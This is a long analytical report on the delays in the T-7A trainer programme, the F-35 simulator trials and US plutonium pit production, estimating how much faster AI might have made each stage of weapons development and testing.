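The quick phase took 22% of the 164 months. By Amdahl's law, if it had taken no time, the whole programme would have been 1.28 times as fast, and the first unit's date would have moved from August 2027 to August 2024. If the date slips to the end of 2028, the quick phase's share of the programme falls to 20%.

The 36 months already reflect any time the digital tools saved. If that work had taken twice as long with older methods, the whole programme would have lasted 200 months, so the tools would have made it 1.22 times as fast. The doubling is an assumption, because nobody designed the same aircraft the old way for comparison. GAO usually counts from programme start, which was September 2018. The prototypes had been flying for almost two years by then, so that measure would show no gain.

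The 22% probably understates how much of the programme was design, because Boeing kept designing after 2016. The production-representative aircraft have a redesigned wing and tail, and they differ from the prototypes in their escape system, electrical system and flight-control software. DOT&E considers the two versions so different that it will leave the prototypes' data out of its final evaluation. Boeing had flown the prototypes on 417 missions by July 2023. Those flights helped engineers find faults, but they did not replace the tests the Air Force needs to judge the finished trainer.

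### Where the models worked

Digital engineering had some of its clearest results in the factory. Suppliers drilled the holes in each part so precisely that workers could fasten the parts together without drilling tens of thousands of holes by hand. Boeing told GAO that this method cut assembly hours for the test aircraft by 80% and drilling mistakes and related defects by about 98%. According to Jackson's article, the digital approach also halved software development time. These are the company's own figures, but if they are roughly right, they support the proponents' claim that a better design tool can also speed up production.

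The models also predicted ordinary flight well. Before the first flight, Boeing's test pilot rehearsed in a simulator running the same software as the aircraft, and he reported "no surprises" in how the jet behaved.

However, an aircraft that takes few hours of labour to assemble can still wait months for a part. In February 2024 Boeing said that supply problems and poor quality in some parts had delayed a test aircraft and the start of production by months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *T-7 Red Hawk Moves into Production with $219M Contract to Boeing*. Government inspectors had earlier found more than 8,000 differences between the test aircraft and the contract's specifications.

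### What the models missed

Physical tests of the escape system exposed the most serious fault. When a pilot ejects, an explosive cord shatters the canopy, small rockets push the seat through the hole, and a parachute opens. Engineers test this sequence by fixing a cockpit to a sled, driving it down a track at high speed and ejecting instrumented dummies. Since 2016 the Air Force has required that the risk of even a moderate injury, such as concussion, be no more than 5%. In the early tests, the blast created enough pressure to cause concussion in more than 20% of ejections.

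Boeing and Air Force officials told GAO that there was little data on how a blast in an enclosed space injures the brain, and few methods for assessing such injuries. A model could therefore represent the cockpit accurately and still estimate the injury poorly. According to European Security & Defence, Boeing said in its defence that the T-7A was the first aircraft to receive a new ejection seat, which had to suit pilots weighing 103 to 245 pounds. Fixing the fault was difficult because the steps of the ejection affect one another. The cord ran directly above the pilot's head to break up large pieces of canopy. Using less explosive in a February 2023 test lowered the pressure, but large fragments still stuck to the dummies.

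That test came 15 months after the previous one. In between, the Air Force had to get the results, analyse them with Boeing, agree on design changes and prepare another run. Officials blamed part of the delay on a dispute with Boeing over how to apply the injury standard. The Air Force eventually paid Boeing $9 million for a study that included four more sled tests. The last sled test, at 550 knots, did not take place until autumn 2026, and the system still awaited final qualification, according to *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test* (Comoglio, 2026).

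Flight tests revealed a second fault. When the wing met the oncoming air at a steep angle, especially at low speed, air flowed over the aircraft in unexpected ways and the wings moved when they should have stayed steady. The trainer has to be highly manoeuvrable at angles of up to 25 degrees, because pilots will fly that way in modern fighters. A programme engineer told GAO that such behaviour is hard to predict with computer models or in a wind tunnel, so traditional design methods might well have missed it too.

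Engineers hoped to correct the problem through the flight-control software, which turns the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. The software depends on assumptions about the airflow, so an error in the aerodynamic model can become an error in the code. In May 2023 Boeing planned to finish the software within months and expected no "major surprises" in the coming flight tests (Breaking Defense, *Boeing backs T-7 amid stinging GAO report*, 2023). Air Force experts predicted five or six more versions, each taking about six months. Their prediction was closer, since a version with full functionality arrived at the end of 2024, and by 2026 Boeing estimated that it would need five more releases to make the initial aircraft usable.

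DOT&E reported that extreme-temperature tests in a climate chamber in February 2024 also revealed several problems and that the programme would have to repeat the tests. The second round took place in June 2025, 16 months later.

Much of the remaining delay came from problems that a model of the aircraft's behavior doesn't cover. Between October 2019 and February 2023, Boeing flew only 42% of its 794 planned test flights because of weather, maintenance and operational problems. It kept one prototype flying by taking parts from the other. In 2026 GAO was still reporting that missing spare parts and maintenance staffing problems kept test aircraft on the ground. Better planning software might have helped, and this part of testing seems easier to improve than the sled runs.

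### The Air Force's verdict and the defence

In May 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that the promise of digital design had been "over-hyped". Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* reports that he considered digital engineering far more efficient than passing documents around. But he thought that it gave engineers no better knowledge of how an unfamiliar design would work, and that they would still have to test it as before.

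Will Roper, who ran Air Force acquisition before 2021 and championed digital engineering there, defended the method in The War Zone's *T-7A Delays Compound Pilot Shortage, Expose Digital Engineering Pitfalls*. He argued that mistakes were inevitable in the first programme to try a fully digital approach, and he criticized fixed-price contracts for development. Roper now runs a digital engineering company, so he has a commercial interest in this view. But Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace analyst quoted in the same article, also blamed the contract, arguing that no amount of digital engineering can make up for a badly underpriced one. The Air Force had expected to pay $19.2 billion, about twice Boeing's winning bid, and by 2023 Boeing had lost more than $1 billion on the programme.

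The fixed-price contract explains some delays better than others. Boeing had to pay for many corrections itself, which gave it a reason to dispute whether a change was necessary. This fits the long gap between sled tests. Neither the contract nor the pandemic, which may have made parts scarcer, explains why the airflow surprised the engineers.

Digital design also contributed to the contract problem. Boeing was confident of being ready by 2024 because it had designed and built the prototypes so quickly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Test T-7 Aircraft Could Help Air Force Make Up for Data*, and it offered a fixed price. This early success seems to have encouraged the company to underestimate the later stages, a mistake that a developer using AI could also make.

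### Digital twins and digital threads

Another defence of digital engineering is that the T-7A never fully tested it. GAO's leading practices, drawn from successful companies, include the use of digital twins and digital threads. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical product that updates automatically with real-time data from it. A digital thread links engineers, officials and users to current data about the product, from design to upkeep. The T-7A has a digital model but neither of these tools, and the Air Force told GAO that it does not plan to develop them.

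Few other programmes have gone further. GAO's 2026 review asked 48 of them about these tools:

| Practice | Programmes that have it under way or planned, in line with GAO's standard |
|---|---|
| Digital twin of the whole system | 4 of 48 |
| Digital thread | 7 of 48 |
| Tests of a complete digital prototype in a simulated operational environment | 4 of 48 |
| Tests of a physical prototype connected to a twin or thread | 5 of 41 |

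Even these counts overstate the use of digital twins, because they include plans. The four programmes with a qualifying twin were still working out how to implement their plans. The twin for one of them, the Navy's MQ-25 drone, received new data only once a quarter. Four more programmes were building or planning "twins" without real-time data, the feature that GAO says separates a twin from an ordinary model.

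Programme offices gave several reasons for the slow uptake. A digital twin needs expensive software and skilled staff at the start, and companies may refuse to share data they consider their property. Classified programmes struggle to connect computers that security rules keep apart. The Pentagon has required digital engineering only in programmes started since December 2023, and officials can grant exceptions.

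The Army's new assault aircraft, FLRAA, may eventually provide a better test. The Army chose it as a model for digital engineering, and the programme is building a digital twin and a digital thread. The programme received two virtual prototypes in July 2025 and plans a first flight in early 2028. Extra weight already threatens some of the aircraft's planned missions, and a 2024 review warned that production could start up to 18 months late. Too few twins are in use for GAO's survey to show whether they shorten development.

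### Could better models have prevented the rework?

A digital twin would probably not have revealed the T-7A's main faults before the first tests, because it needs data from a physical aircraft, gathered in flights or sled runs. After a failed test, it could have shown engineers sooner why the test had failed and whether a proposed fix was likely to work. That would have shortened each round of rework, but the first round would still have been necessary.

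Better analysis might have caught part of the escape-system problem earlier. An independent study that Boeing commissioned in 2022 found that fairly small design changes could greatly affect pilots' safety. The position of the explosive cord was visible in the design from the start, and a similar study before the first sled test might have saved a round of redesign. But the 2022 study drew on earlier test results, and the shortage of data on brain injuries would have remained.

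Current AI could do more than the tools Boeing used, which were mainly three-dimensional models and shared engineering data. For example, it could write and check flight-control software faster. The Air Force's estimate of six months per software version does not separate coding from flight testing, so the possible time saving is unclear. AI might also predict airflow better after training on data from other aircraft, though Kendall's objection would still apply to a design unlike any of them. The T-7A is also weak evidence of how often such faults occur, because it is a single programme with an unusually low bid and a poor relationship between customer and contractor.

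There was a 15-month gap between sled tests, but after February 2023 the Air Force planned to run one every three months. If it had managed that pace earlier, a rough estimate is that its pilots might have started flying the new aircraft up to a year sooner. The actual gain would probably have been smaller, because Boeing was still finishing the five test aircraft in early 2023. Earlier flights would also have exposed the same software faults, and the software might have become the bottleneck instead.

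## The F-35 simulator: replacing flight tests with simulation

The T-7A's engineers designed the aircraft with computer models and evaluated it with physical tests. For the F-35, Lockheed Martin's stealth fighter, the Pentagon did part of the evaluation in a simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. Pilots used it to fly combat trials that no test range could stage. Officials had expected the simulator to be ready in 2017, but the trials did not take place until 2023. JSE is a physics-based simulator with human pilots, not an AI system, so its history is only indirect evidence about AI.

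### Why the F-35 needed it

Realistic operational tests of the F-35 have to include the air defences of a country such as China or Russia, with many radars, missiles and fighters working together. Test ranges can reproduce only a small part of those defences. The F-35 test team had 16 emulators, devices that imitate the signals of enemy radars. Moving 13 of them from Nevada and updating their software for four trials off California took from August 2019 to April 2020, and the team flew the trials in July 2020. That year DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, concluded that only the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) could adequately evaluate the F-35, short of combat against a near-equal opponent.

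Secrecy also limits flight tests. Pilots avoid some tactics on open ranges because foreign observers could learn from watching, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE*.

At Patuxent River, pilots in separate simulator cockpits fly together as a formation. Each cockpit runs F-35 In-a-Box, Lockheed Martin's adaptation of the software in the real aircraft. Government software simulates the rest of the battle, including the weapons, the terrain and the enemy. It calculates in real time how radar and infrared signals travel, accounting for clouds, mountains and the angle of each aircraft. Intelligence data determine how enemy aircraft and missiles perform. Other pilots can fly the enemy fighters.

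The simulator can run eight to 12 missions a day, with eight F-35s facing as many as 20 opponents, which is more than a single squadron could use. Live flying is much harder to organize. According to POGO, a watchdog group, so many F-35s needed maintenance during the range trials that the team struggled to launch four of the same variant together, which invalidated some tests.

### Eight years of preparation, three weeks of trials

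The test plan required 64 trials in the simulator. In 11 of them the F-35s defended against enemy aircraft, in 22 they defended against cruise missiles, and in 31 they attacked well-defended territory. Lockheed Martin was developing an earlier simulator for this purpose until 2015, when the F-35 programme office gave the job to a government team. The expected date then slipped repeatedly:

| Date of forecast | What officials expected |
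|---|---|
| 2015 | Simulator complete in 2017 |
| November 2019 | First use in July 2020 |
| Late 2020 | Trials finished in mid-to-late 2021 |
| December 2021 | No official date |
| January 2023 | Trials finished by the end of August 2023 |
| Actual result | Trials finished on 21 September 2023 |

A committee of senior officials accredited the simulator, formally accepting JSE for these trials, on 1 September 2023. The trials therefore took three weeks at most, less than 1% of the time since 2015. By Amdahl's law, a tool that halved the preparation could have saved four years of work on the simulator, far more than one that made the trials instant.

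The time saved on the whole test would have been smaller, because other parts of the test were late too. The team did not finish its range trials until June 2021, when it received software that corrected faults blocking the last missile shot. Operational testing would have lasted until then even if the simulator had been ready in 2017. By this estimate, the simulator alone delayed the end of testing by about 27 months.

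### What took the time

Part of the delay came about because the government team underestimated the work of joining many complicated models and getting the result accredited, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter of DOT&E's 2021 annual report. Outside experts reviewed the project in May 2021 and concluded that it needed more money and staff. The pandemic caused further delays.

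A legal dispute also arose when Lockheed Martin claimed ownership of nine algorithms in F-35 In-a-Box (Trimble, Hudson and Bruno, 2019, *Lockheed And Pentagon Joust Over Lucrative F-35 Data Rights*). Government auditors found no proof that the company had developed them entirely at its own expense, so they decided the algorithms belonged to the government. Lockheed Martin appealed. The head of the F-35 programme told Congress that the dispute had delayed the simulator, which was by then two and a half years late.

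The dispute can't explain the whole delay, because the trials took place seven months before the two sides settled it in April 2024. It had more effect on later work on the simulator. The settlement allowed engineers to put the aircraft's current software into the simulator, according to the F-35 Joint Program Office (2024), and they began that August. Faster programming would not have resolved the dispute over who owned the code.

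In its annual reports, DOT&E emphasised validation most, which means using real-world data to show that a simulation's results can be trusted for a given purpose. The team compared parts of the simulator, and then the whole system, with data from F-35 flight tests. If the real radar detects a target at 100 kilometres and the simulated one detects it at 115, engineers have to work out whether the error is in the model of the radar, the target or the air between them. After correcting it, they have to repeat every earlier comparison that the change might have affected.

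Checking the simulator created a rework loop like those in a physical test programme. According to Navy Times, in October 2022 nearly three-quarters of the simulator's components were likely to pass, but DOT&E expected further checks to reveal more problems. They did, and the simulator still had 65 known deficiencies when the trials began. DOT&E judged that the team had compensated for them well enough for the results to count.

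The simulator's model of the enemy is harder to validate than its model of the F-35. Testers can compare the simulated aircraft with flight data from the real one, but those data can't show whether a Chinese missile behaves as American intelligence analysts believe.

### Validation has to be repeated

The 2023 accreditation covered one version of the F-35. Each major software update changes how the aircraft behaves, so the simulator needs a new model, which the team must validate. Engineers began installing the next model in August 2024. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, from its report on fiscal 2025, lists accreditation as planned for early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The previous year's plan was fiscal 2026. DOT&E also judged that the Pentagon had paid for too few later models.

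If AI had halved the time needed to install and validate this model, the simulator might have been ready about a year sooner. But the aircraft's software was late. Developers had planned three versions and needed at least 13, and dedicated operational testing didn't start until September 2025. A simulator finished much earlier would have had to wait for the software it was meant to represent.

The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) added trials that ranges could not provide, but the test team still flew its range missions. For the F-35's later updates, the programme office tried to reduce flying by doing more of the testing in Lockheed Martin's laboratories and simulations. The plan did not work. By 2021 the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) had found that these facilities could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or enough complex targets. This is the F-35's closest test of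 whether simulation can replace flights, and the result favours the sceptics, at least for the tools of that time.

### Production went ahead anyway

The late trials delayed formal approval of full-rate production much more than they delayed the aircraft. The Pentagon had hoped to give that approval in December 2019 but did not do so until March 2024. Lockheed Martin had already been making more than 100 aircraft a year since 2019, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon finally approves F-35 for full rate production after 5-year delay*. The US Marine Corps had declared its first F-35s operational in 2015. More than 900 F-35s existed when the trials ended, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023).

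The simulator was a bottleneck for the F-35's last trials and for the approval that depended on them, but it had little effect on deliveries. Because the trial results came late, a serious fault might have forced the services to modify hundreds of aircraft. Generals expressed confidence in the F-35 around the time of the trials, but DOT&E's full assessment is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much the trials revealed.

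The pattern has continued with an upgraded set of onboard computers. By the end of September 2025, Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 F-35s with the new computers, but users had not completed any dedicated operational tests of them. None of the jets delivered to the US services was ready for combat.

### A training network

Once the simulator worked, the military also used it for training. In fiscal 2024, 820 F-35 pilots trained at Patuxent River. By the end of that year the site was turning people away, according to *Air Force, Navy Aircraft Simulator Facility Stretching Its Wings* (Heckmann, 2025). The services planned to have five large sites by the end of 2025. Aircraft carriers were already using smaller versions, and one ship had versions for four types of aircraft.

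The Navy has installed four cockpits for the F-22, an older stealth fighter, beside the eight F-35 cockpits at Patuxent River, according to DVIDS, a US military media service. The Space Force is adding its own capabilities to the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), according to *Space Force teaming with Air Force on Joint Simulation Environment* (Albon, 2025). A 2026 contract notice on FedOps describes JSE as an Air Force programme for several generations of aircraft. Expansion has also been slow. In April 2024, the Navy planned to add three more aircraft types at Patuxent River within the year, but it later postponed one to 2025 and two to 2026, according to Alert 5's *NAWCAD achieves fifth-generation integration milestone with F-35 and F-22 Joint Training*.

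Simulator training helps fielding directly, because a unit needs skilled pilots as well as aircraft. It can also begin before validation ends, because a small error in a missile's range may matter little to a pilot practising teamwork, even though it could change the result of a test. The team planned to offer the updated F-35 model for use about a year before it was due to be accredited for operational tests.

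### Where AI could save time

One way AI could help with testing is by approximating slow calculations. Engineers run a detailed physics model thousands of times and train a neural network to predict its results. The network can then approximate results for similar cases much faster than the physics model can calculate them. FourCastNet, the weather model mentioned earlier, is an example of how large the speedup can be. Faster calculations would not have shortened the F-35 trials, because people were flying the missions in real time. They would help more in a study with simulated pilots, which could run thousands of missions overnight.

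AI can also write the scenarios. Instead of having staff place every enemy radar by hand, a program could vary the positions, weather and tactics and look for combinations in which the aircraft fails. The larger number of missions has a statistical benefit. If a weapon succeeds in n independent trials of the same mission, evaluators can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

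With 64 successes the limit is about 4.6%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. But both figures apply to the simulated world. If a real enemy radar has a longer range than the modelled one, all 1,000 missions contain the same error, and running more will not reveal it.

Live tests would still have to find such errors, and AI could help choose which tests to fly. Suppose engineers know that a wing starts to behave badly at some angle between 0 and 32 degrees, and want to find it to the nearest degree. Testing every degree in turn could take 31 flights. If each flight instead halves the remaining range, five are enough. Real problems have more variables, but the principle is still to fly the test that will remove the most uncertainty. Safety limits the saving, because test pilots approach dangerous conditions gradually and would not start at 16 degrees.

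After a flight, software could compare the recordings with the simulation and suggest which model is wrong. This may be the most valuable use for JSE, since so much of the delay came from finding and correcting differences. The software would not supply missing flight data, however, and in 2020 DOT&E complained that the programme was doing little to coordinate its test flights with the simulator's data needs.

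There is little evidence of actual savings. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), both former directors of DOT&E, describe AI tools that write test cases and trace requirements, and suggest that AI could coordinate tests across many laboratories. Their clearest example of time saved is the Army's experimental AI Flow, which can update old code and write acquisition documents in minutes instead of weeks. They give no such figure for testing a weapon, and they write that few projects have shown true operational testing with model-based methods.

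### Designs unlike the old ones

A simulation is least reliable for a design that differs from those used to validate it. At small angles, for example, a wing's lift rises almost in proportion to its angle to the oncoming air, with the lift coefficient increasing by about 0.1 per degree. A neural network trained only on flights at angles up to 10 degrees could match all of that data and then predict a lift coefficient of 2 at 20 degrees. But many wings stall at around 15 degrees, when the air stops following the upper surface, so the true figure could be half the prediction.

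A model that solves the equations of airflow is more likely to predict the stall, because the same physics applies at every angle. But engineers simplify turbulence to make the calculation manageable, and they must check those simplifications against experiments. A neural network trained on the model's results reproduces its errors. US nuclear laboratories face a harder version of this problem because they no longer carry out explosive tests of their warheads.

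AI should therefore save the most testing on modest changes to a familiar weapon, where old data still apply. If AI also leads engineers to designs less like earlier weapons, they could need more physical tests. Engineers can train several models and run a live test wherever the predictions differ. This catches some errors, but models trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer.

### Digital prototypes in other programmes

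Only four of the 48 American weapons programmes in GAO's 2026 survey had started or planned digital tests of a whole weapon: the MQ-25 drone, the FLRAA assault aircraft, a radar jammer and a group of missile-warning satellites. But at least 30 had tested a physical prototype in realistic conditions or planned to, out of the 41 programmes to which that practice applied. Most of the programmes GAO excluded from the 41 were for spacecraft, which are hard to test where they will operate and so have more to gain from simulation.

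Managers of the Army's XM30 infantry vehicle plan to feed all the data from physical tests into a digital twin before a later round of production tests. The staff of an Army air-defence system, who had not decided whether to build a twin, told GAO that building and validating one takes considerable time. The F-35 simulator also took a long time to build and validate.

GAO has also recommended that the Pentagon change its testing policy, including by involving testers earlier and making more use of digital twins. According to GAO, the department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

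### Fewer people to check the results

Some officials hope that simulation will speed up testing, but the Pentagon has shrunk DOT&E, the office that judges whether simulation results are good enough. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered DOT&E to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 people held such posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 the number of posts had risen to 45.

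The remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). They also lost normal access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though some left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on the faster buying route.

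Hegseth argued that the cuts would save $300 million a year and help troops get the best systems sooner. In a later speech about weapons buying, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A soldier who waits five more years for a thoroughly tested weapon has to fight with the old one until then, and test reports don't count the harm from that delay. Some oversight may also duplicate work the services already do.

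The remaining staff warned GAO that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults. Schmidt and Guertin add that less testing can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a weapon whose limits they don't know. GAO did not identify any fielded weapon with a fault that the smaller office had missed. That offers little reassurance, because the cuts are recent, such faults may take years to appear, and fewer people are looking for them.

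From 2018 the F-35 programme office tried to release a software update every six months. The updates delivered some valuable features, including a system that stops pilots from flying into the ground, but the schedule left little time for operational testing. After one update reached combat units, pilots and crews found several problems, and the programme had to develop a new version. The services wanted it in March 2020 and got it in July, about 13 months after the first test flight of that series. Users then found eight more deficiencies, two of them in the most serious category. The shorter test period had moved part of the testing to the squadrons, and the programme still needed time to fix the problems they found.

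## US nuclear warheads: simulated tests and scarce production

Simulation added to the F-35's flight tests without replacing them, but the United States has stopped full tests of its nuclear warheads. It set off more than 1,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and September 1992, and none since. Its weapons laboratories now use supercomputers, old test data and smaller experiments to judge whether warheads would work. This is the best evidence for the proponents' claim that simulation can replace a physical trial. But the country now struggles to make plutonium cores, an essential part of its warheads, which supports the sceptics.

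### Certifying warheads without explosions

Until 1992, American designers exploded a new warhead underground, compared the result with their prediction and corrected the design. Congress suspended nuclear tests that year, and in 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning them, though the Senate refused to ratify it. The Energy Department replaced these tests with a programme called stockpile stewardship. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency within the department, now runs the programme.

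Each year, staff take some warheads out of the stockpile and inspect their parts for signs of ageing. The three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) also carry out experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. At Los Alamos, giant X-ray machines film experiments on substitute materials, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Scientists use the measurements to improve their simulations, which they also check against records of past explosions. The laboratories' directors then report whether each type of warhead is still safe and reliable, and whether they need an explosive test to determine this.

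The method worked largely because the laboratories already had validation data from full-scale tests of the designs in service. The F-35 team, by contrast, had to collect its flight data while the aircraft was still changing.

Most US warhead work since 1992 has extended the lives of existing warheads. NNSA says that the W93, a planned new warhead, will use nuclear components based on previously tested designs. Simulations therefore have to predict only the effects of modest changes, such as an aged part or a replacement material, and they are most reliable for changes of this kind.

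Replacing nuclear test explosions with simulations did not make development faster. The laboratories needed many years, new supercomputers and new experimental machines before they trusted their simulations, and for most of that time the United States was not trying to field new designs. The case shows that simulation can replace tests the government has ruled out, but it can't be used to measure how much time simulation saves.

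Newer plans may push simulation to its limits. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Xiaodon Liang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 David Beck, NNSA's deputy administrator for defence programmes, told the agency to demonstrate at least two "novel Rapid Capability nuclear weapons systems" by the end of 2028. The old test data still apply if "novel" means a new combination of tested parts, but the laboratories would have much less to check their simulations against if it means an untested nuclear design. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing on an "equal basis" with other nuclear powers, but Beck's memo left the next steps undecided.

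### The missing cores

The United States made plutonium cores, called pits, in large numbers at the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado until 1989. Los Alamos made just 31 between 2007 and 2011, according to Xiaodon Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*. In October 2024, the laboratory finished the first pit of a new series for the W87-1 warhead, which will go on the Air Force's planned Sentinel missile. In 2025 ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication, reported that NNSA had not said how many more pits it had made since.

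Rocky Flats, the factory that made warhead cores, closed three years before the last US nuclear test, so simulation did not cause this bottleneck. For decades the country could manage without a replacement because it kept its old warheads and their cores. It needed a factory again once it wanted new warheads.

By law, NNSA must be able to make at least 80 cores a year by 2030. Its plan, adopted in 2018, divides the work between 30 a year at Los Alamos in New Mexico and 50 a year at a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Officials admitted in 2022 that they would miss the 2030 date, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023). Targets have since become more ambitious at Los Alamos, while the Savannah River plant has fallen behind:

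| Source of the goal or forecast | Los Alamos | Savannah River |
|---|---|---|
| Plan of 2018 and later law | 30 a year by 2026 | 50 a year, for a total of 80 by 2030 |
| GAO, February 2026 | 30 a year by December 2028 | Complete in September 2035, 50 a year from 2036 |
| Beck's memo, February 2026 | At least 60 a year by the end of 2028 | – |
| Energy Secretary, April 2026 | 100 in total during this administration, then 80 a year as soon as 2030 | Not needed for the 2030 goal |

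Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave his goals to a House subcommittee and said that production at Los Alamos had "just begun", according to Salem (2026) in *EnergySec*. The administration's term ends in January 2029, 33 months after he spoke. If few cores existed when he spoke, the laboratory would have to average about 36 a year to reach 100 by the end of the term. GAO did not expect it to reach even a lower rate until the end of 2028. Making 80 a year there would require 2.7 times the originally planned output. The laboratory's director had said in March that it was ahead of schedule for 30 a year by 2028. That is encouraging for the older target, but outsiders can't judge the newer ones without published production figures.

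The cost of the Savannah River plant has risen more than its schedule has slipped. In 2021 NNSA expected to spend $6.9–11.1 billion and finish between October 2031 and September 2035. By 2025 it estimated that the main building alone would cost over $22 billion and expected to finish in September 2035, the end of the original range, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026). Officials told GAO that this date might slip too. In October 2026 NNSA set an official baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

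The shortage of new cores limits how fast the United States can build new warheads much more than it threatens the old ones. The government counted 3,748 warheads in its stockpile in September 2023. Replacing every core would take about 47 years at 80 a year, or 125 years at 30 a year. But JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded in March 2026 that the existing cores are "aging slowly" and that the changes give no reason to doubt their present performance. In 2006 it had put the minimum lifetime of most types at over 100 years.

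Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, conclude that NNSA is cutting corners on safety to solve a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. JASON is more cautious in its public summary and encourages NNSA to keep building up the ability to make cores, in case ageing causes problems later.

### Why the plants are late

GAO lists many causes of delay and higher cost at the two sites. The table's categories are approximate because some causes fit more than one.

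| Cause | Site | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies are qualified to make gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium | Los Alamos | Physical |
| Several projects need the same space in a working plutonium building | Los Alamos | Physical |
| Design and budget reviews can take about a year before construction | Savannah River | Regulatory |
| A new power line needed an environmental assessment | Los Alamos | Regulatory |
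| The contractor delivered designs late and was slow to order gloveboxes | Savannah River | Managerial |
| NNSA added requirements, such as backup equipment and space for future work | Savannah River | Managerial |
| The project could not hire enough qualified design engineers | Savannah River | Physical and managerial |

The physical limits are clearest at Los Alamos, which has the country's only fully operational, full-capacity plutonium building. Workers there have to remove old equipment and install new equipment while others make cores. A project to replace the fire alarms, for example, is running 17 months late, mainly because more urgent projects need the same space. NNSA also prioritized finishing the first W87-1 core in 2024, which delayed the equipment needed for regular production.

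Design work has caused much of the delay to the Savannah River plant. NNSA chose its approach in June 2021 and, as of April 2026, expected to finish the design that September. Design would take 63 of the 171 months from then to completion, or 37%. If AI had halved the design time and everything else had followed in sequence, the plant could have opened about two and a half years earlier. Accounts of AI in weapons design tend to overlook this considerable potential gain from faster factory design.

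The real gain would probably be smaller because the stages overlap. Contractors have already begun demolition and bought some equipment under ten early work packages, which should take until 2031. AI might have made up for some of the missing engineers, but it would not have stopped NNSA from changing its plans. The agency decided to fit the plant's training centre with equipment nearly identical to the plant's own, and the estimated cost rose from $370 million to over $2 billion. In August 2025 it dropped some of those requirements, which greatly reduced the cost.

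New inventions would help even less. By August 2022, outside reviewers had judged all 33 of the plant's critical technologies mature enough for NNSA to set a budget and schedule. The remaining work was to settle the design, order the equipment and install it.

Poor management is a common complaint across NNSA's construction programme. By June 2025, delays to its 16 largest current projects totalled 30 years, compared with nine in 2023, and cost overruns had reached $4.8 billion. GAO attributes these mostly to weak management by the site contractors, poor work by their suppliers and rising prices, but does not say how many months each cause added. Wright told Congress that the agency's record over the last decade or two had "not been good". Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* reports that NNSA still has no complete schedule for core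 production across all its sites, which GAO first recommended in 2020.

The Energy Department is trying to shorten the regulatory part without AI. In March 2025 Wright ordered it to let lower-ranking officials approve more projects and to hold fewer independent reviews of projects costing $300 million to $1 billion. According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026), these changes are too recent to have shown an effect, and fewer reviews could mean finding problems later. A separate decision, meant to save time, let NNSA set a budget for the far more expensive Savannah River plant when 60% of the design was complete instead of the usual 90%. But the contractor's package for an independent cost estimate was too incomplete to use, and the contractor had to submit another months later.

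Cores are also only one of the parts a warhead needs. A new uranium plant at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee is six years late, and a lithium plant there will probably be about six years late too. If AI doubled the output of cores, the supply of uranium or lithium could then limit warhead production. The older facilities can still do familiar work quickly. In September, NNSA (2026) announced that Y-12 had finished a set of components for the B61-13 bomb seven months ahead of schedule. Unlike the cores, these components came from a plant that was already running, and the announcement does not credit any AI tool.

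### What the Genesis Mission promises

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the fullest official version of the proponents' reply. It aims to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI tools. Of its 26 published challenges, Scientific American counts seven that concern nuclear weapons and national security. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* covers almost every stage at which the warhead programme is slow:

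| Problem | What AI would do | Numerical target |
|---|---|---|
| Slow handoff from design to production | Link models of the weapon and the factory, so that engineers can adjust both together | None |
| Scarce experimental facilities | Plan and steer experiments, and analyse results as they arrive | None |
| Slow qualification of materials | Choose candidates, direct robotic laboratories and assemble the evidence for approval | One development task cut from months to days |
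| Safety paperwork | Draft safety analyses and work plans | Over 50% less time on planning and documentation |
| Old test records on paper and film | Turn them into searchable data for simulations | About ten times less manual cataloguing |

These are all targets, and the document reports no results for them. It says the new link between design and production will deliver weapons "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost" but doesn't specify how large a fraction.

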